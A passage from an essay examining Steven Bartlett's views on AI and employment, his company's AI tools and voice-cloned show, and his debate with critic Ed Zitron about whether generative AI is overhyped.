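Bartlett was more interested in what people would do all day. He said people choose to work, and that even someone with unlimited money tends to go back to work or find something else to do. He liked the idea of spending more time outdoors and with friends. When Gawdat added that he would "do absolutely nothing", Bartlett said that didn't sound fantastic. They were talking on a Saturday, and Bartlett was going downstairs to work afterwards because he enjoyed it.

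Gawdat thought this reflected Bartlett more than it reflected most people. He asked Bartlett to consider a single mother with three jobs, and argued that most people would happily give up a 60-hour week if they could love their families and live decently. Gawdat is right that a man who owns his company and likes his work is a poor guide to how a call-centre worker would feel about losing her job. But Bartlett's doubt was also about competition. When Gawdat suggested that everyone could keep their job and work ten hours a week with AI's help, Bartlett objected that countries and businesses would still compete, and he expected the most ruthless country to win.

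He was nevertheless drawn to a future with less work. Billionaires working on AI had told him privately that they were investing in football clubs, live music and festivals because they expected people to have a lot of free time. "That sounds good," Bartlett said. A similar prediction had haunted him two months earlier, when he described it to Hinton as a dystopia rather than an age of abundance. Football clubs and festivals need paying customers, just as breathwork retreats do, so the billionaires' investments also depend on people without jobs having money to spend.

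Bartlett's girlfriend had been predicting for two years that society would split into people who chose a simpler life built around community and people who pursued technology, including brain chips. He had privately doubted her, but now thought she might be right.

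## How does he use AI in business, and what does he advise others to do?

Bartlett uses AI throughout his companies and sells AI tools to other podcasters. He advises people to experiment early with technology that frightens them. He thinks that work anyone can produce with AI will lose its value, and he plans to invest up to $400 million in businesses built around creators.

### ZenChat and the first voice experiments

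In June 2023, Bartlett showed Gawdat a WhatsApp service called ZenChat. He said on The Diary of a CEO that users could type in the name of almost any famous person and choose the length of the voice note. Bartlett thought its version of Gary Vaynerchuk was "kind of accurate" and had sent Vaynerchuk the result, but he didn't say whether he had asked permission first.

He had also asked ChatGPT for questions to put to Gawdat, and joked that it had already replaced him. Later in 2023 he joined a Spotify pilot that used OpenAI's technology to translate podcasts into other languages in the host's own voice. Unlike ZenChat, which gave famous people words they had never spoken, the pilot reproduced things he had really said.

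### *100 CEOs* and the voice clone

In 2025 Bartlett's company released *100 CEOs with Steven Bartlett*, an animated documentary series about business figures such as Richard Branson and Elon Musk. A synthetic clone of Bartlett's voice narrates it. Katsha (2025), in *Steven Bartlett’s New Podcast Is Hosted By His AI Clone*, cites Business Insider's report that Bartlett writes the initial scripts and AI handles the rest of the production. The studio used AI video, speech and audio tools from Runway, ElevenLabs and Wondercraft. Georgie Holt, who co-founded the studio with Bartlett, said he was "still very involved in the scripting and the writing".

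Bartlett gave a different account of an AI show in a video filmed at his London headquarters, apparently in 2025. According to Sozai's transcript, *Diary Of A CEO Founder Rejected A $100M Deal*, he said his team had started a show "using me" that he didn't record, write or publish. He didn't name it, so he may have meant an earlier pilot. If he meant *100 CEOs*, he contradicted the show's description on Podnews' *100 CEOs with Steven Bartlett*, which reads "written by me, Steven Bartlett, brought to life by AI". Perhaps he drafted scripts that AI then rewrote. Until someone clears this up, the clone's output isn't good evidence of what Bartlett thinks.

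The description discloses that AI made the show, but not that the voice is synthetic. A listener could think "brought to life by AI" refers only to the animation.

Katsha calls the reviews mixed. One listener, a self-described "huge fan", said it felt like "an AI podcast with zero soul". Podnews lists an Apple Podcasts score of 3.5 from 17 ratings, too few to show what the whole audience thought. Bartlett said the show he described in the video was doing "very, very well", but gave no figures.

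His reason for making AI shows comes from *The Innovator's Dilemma*, a business book about how successful companies lose to new technologies that at first look worse than what they already sell. He set up a team called Flight X to disrupt his main business before somebody else did, by making AI podcasts that held listeners better than his existing shows. He acknowledged that no listener or sponsor had asked him for an AI podcast, and saw this as a reason to start early, because customers don't ask for disruptive products in advance. But they don't ask for bad products either, so he can learn very little from the lack of demand.

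He also argued that if AI writing and speech got 5% better every month, an AI show would eventually equal one he had flown across the world to record. That rate would make the tools about 80% better after a year. He thought the real rate was nearer 10% a month, which would more than triple their quality in a year, but he didn't explain how he had measured it. The argument also depends on listeners accepting AI shows once the quality is high enough, but the fan who complained about soul may have wanted a person.

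### Flightcast, staffing and human creators

In October 2025 Bartlett and Rox C, a former engineer for the YouTuber MrBeast, launched Flightcast, a hosting platform for video podcasts. According to The Drop's *Steven Bartlett launches podcast hosting platform* (2025), Flightcast's AI writes transcripts, titles, descriptions and chapters. It also cuts clips and posts them automatically to test which highlights do best, and users can ask it questions about their audience data. Rox C described the platform as the "entire Diary of a CEO playbook" turned into software. Bartlett said it had taken two years of work.

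In August 2026, Bartlett described how his staff use AI when he interviewed the technology critic Ed Zitron for The Diary of a CEO episode *The Man Who Calls BS On AI* (2026). He said about 95% of people at his company used a tool such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini every day. AI agents went through the show's data, read a guest's past interviews and sent him a report of 20 to 50 pages before the guest arrived. Agents also sorted his inboxes, which his chief of staff used to do.

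The chief of staff now does other work, and Bartlett said the company was "hiring like crazy". This fits his prediction a year earlier about his three assistants, although such a prediction is more likely to hold at a growing company.

Recruitment remains his "absolute obsession". In the London video he said that he recruited seven days a week until 3 a.m., and that attracting exceptional people was the foundation of business. He also said that human relationships were "not going out of fashion in a world of AI" and that he believed the future of media was "human-led, human-hosted". He was therefore running a team to replace human hosts while betting that it would fail, which is a reasonable hedge because he owns both human-hosted and AI-hosted shows.

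In September 2026 he put more money behind human creators when his holding company and Authentic, which owns more than 50 brands, launched OBSN, a venture to help creators expand into products, events and licensing. In the announcement, Podnews' *Steven Bartlett and Authentic Launch 'OBSN'* (2026), he predicted that creators would be at the centre of the next generation of global media companies and consumer brands. He said he aimed to invest up to $400 million in creator businesses over the coming years. *Steven Bartlett Wants to Invest $400 Million in Creator Businesses* (Cobb, 2026) quotes him on the growing importance of "sovereignty", which he defines as owning the relationship with one's audience.

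He didn't mention AI when he announced the investment, so it isn't direct evidence that he thinks human hosts will beat synthetic ones. But it would be an odd investment if he expected audiences to stop caring who made what they watch.

### His advice to workers and founders

In the London video, Bartlett said that if he had children, he would tell them that what they studied mattered much less than whether they would "lean in to bizarre behavior". By this he meant trying things that feel weird and go against what they think they know. He gave the example of how, at 18, he didn't know how marketing worked, so he started experimenting with social media when other people were negative about it.

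He added that pessimism "correlates to disruption", because people who criticise a technology are often afraid that it will take their jobs. That may be true of some critics, but people also criticise technologies that go on to fail. Bartlett himself told Zitron that the metaverse, the virtual world on which technology companies spent heavily, was "a bit of a joke". His own success is also weak evidence for adopting new technologies early, since people who were early to adopt one that failed are rarely interviewed.

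He compared technological change to a bulldozer that is coming for everyone, including him, and said people can either be hit by it or drive it. "So yes, I'm scared," he said, before asking what people should do with that energy. The advice to drive the bulldozer is better for founders than for employees. A founder who automates half her work keeps the time or money she saves, but if an employee does the same, his employer may need fewer people, which is the problem Gawdat had raised with his call-centre example.

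He advises founders to run more experiments. He argued that the right answer to any business question changes faster and faster, so whoever tests the most ideas will find it first. His company has a full-time "failure and experimentation team" and gives a weekly trophy to whoever has failed the most. He also thinks founders should spend 20 times as many hours meeting potential recruits.

His advice to Zitron's listeners was more cautious about AI. He said LinkedIn posts written with ChatGPT or Claude would be "shit", because everybody else uses the same tools. He argued that when anyone can make something, it stops being valuable, so people should put their effort into taste, judgement and personal experience. This is his most useful advice, because he explains where to use AI as well as urging people to try it. It also counts against *100 CEOs*, because another company could make a narrated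 history of Elon Musk's career with the same three tools, and only Bartlett's name and voice would set his version apart.

### The argument with Ed Zitron

Zitron runs a public relations firm, writes a newsletter and hosts a podcast about the technology industry. He told Bartlett that generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and code, was a "con". He thinks AI companies exaggerate what it can do and hide how much money it loses. Bartlett pushed back for much of the two-and-a-half-hour conversation. He said he was "trying to form my own opinion" rather than arguing for the sake of it, so his replies are better evidence of his views than a host's objections usually are.

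Bartlett began by saying that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about 60 days, while TikTok took nine months. He also cited a figure that 88% of organisations regularly use AI for at least one business function. Zitron answered that Google and Microsoft push AI on people who open a search page or a document, and that the companies sell it far below cost. He cited an estimate that someone with a $200-a-month ChatGPT subscription can use $14,000 worth of tokens at list prices. Tokens are the units of text by which AI companies charge business customers. Zitron admitted that nobody outside the companies knows the true cost. Bartlett agreed that subsidies accounted for most of the demand.

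His fiancée was a better example. She runs a business alone, writes in English as a second language and used to pay a designer for images she couldn't make herself. Bartlett said she would call AI transformative. Zitron asked whether she would pay the full price. Bartlett didn't know what that price was, but she had been paying a designer, so she might well pay much more than today's price.

They also disagreed about errors. Bartlett said he no longer saw outright hallucinations, the false statements that AI systems present as fact. He cited a leaderboard on which the error rate for simple summaries had fallen from 21.8% to about 0.7% in four years. Zitron asked how the test defined a simple task, and Bartlett said he didn't know. Zitron had recently asked an AI tool for Microsoft's share price history and, because he knew the company, noticed a figure of $575, which the shares had never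 reached. Bartlett would miss any errors he didn't recognise, so his impression that they have gone is weaker evidence than the leaderboard.

Bartlett argued that people should compare AI with the realistic alternative, such as an intern who also makes mistakes and has gaps in her knowledge, instead of with perfection. Zitron replied that an intern learns and earns trust, and that the learning matters as much as the finished work. Bartlett thought most customers cared only about the result. Both can be right, depending on the task. Someone who wants last month's revenue figure needs only the correct number, but a writer who works through a difficult subject with his editor also gains from the process.

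Bartlett compared AI with early cars, which broke down often and cost more than horses. Zitron said AI progress had already hit diminishing returns, and mocked the evaluation group METR's tests, which count a model as able to do a task if it succeeds half the time. That is a fair complaint about reliability, but not evidence of a plateau. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) put the length of task that public models complete half the time at up to 27 hours of skilled human work, compared with about one hour in March 2025. Luu's *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* gives another reason for caution about Zitron's forecasts. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", and its revenue grew 22% the following year.

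Zitron conceded that AI had improved at coding and was very good at technical support. Bartlett conceded that companies were overspending, and compared them to hungry people on a desert island stampeding towards a banana tree. He said the technology had real value but wouldn't say that it justified the investment. By the end, they disagreed mainly about AI's long-term promise.

### Does he profit from both fear and adoption?

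Bartlett's clearest financial interest in AI is Flightcast, which sells it. His media company also has a stake in synthetic presenters through *100 CEOs*. Sataua mentions Bartlett's investment fund but doesn't list its holdings. Penguin, his publisher, says his other investments focus on blockchain, biotechnology, space, Web 3 and social media. It is unclear from these accounts whether he owns shares in any company that develops leading AI models.

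Some of his commercial partners depend heavily on AI. LinkedIn and Oracle are among the brands that work with his studio, according to Sozai's transcript. Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, sells computing power to OpenAI, and Oracle is building a huge data centre with OpenAI in Texas. The sponsors of the Zitron episode were Fiverr, a marketplace for freelancers, and Saily, which sells mobile data to travellers. Neither is mainly an AI company, but Bartlett said in the Fiverr advertisement that he had used its service to find specialists in areas including "AI-native strategy". He told Fortune that he had personally approached the founders of about 70% of his podcast partners, so these relationships partly reflect his own choices.

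Zitron accused AI companies of frightening people with the thought of being left behind and then selling them the software. A critic could make a similar accusation against Bartlett. His episodes about AI catastrophe attract an audience, which earns him money from sponsors. He then advises that audience to respond to its fear by adopting AI early, and he owns a company that sells AI tools. On this argument, he gains whether people are alarmed by AI or excited about it, and loses only if they stop paying attention. In the Fiverr advertisement, about thirteen minutes before Zitron's accusation, Bartlett told listeners that successful businesses hire specialists in new fields "to keep themselves ahead".

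In his defence, using AI is consistent with fearing what it may become. Bartlett believes that competition will drive AI forward whatever he does. If he is right, refusing to let software cut his clips would cost him money without making anyone safer. The danger he described to Suleyman comes from systems far more capable than people, not from tools that write podcast titles.

That is a better answer to a charge of hypocrisy than to a charge of conflict of interest. A host can be sincerely afraid of AI and still have a financial reason to choose the most frightening guest or title. The Zitron interview is some evidence that Bartlett isn't guided only by money, because he gave a long hearing to a man who thinks both the fears and the products are oversold. However, his team released it under a title that calls AI "The World's Greatest SCAM".
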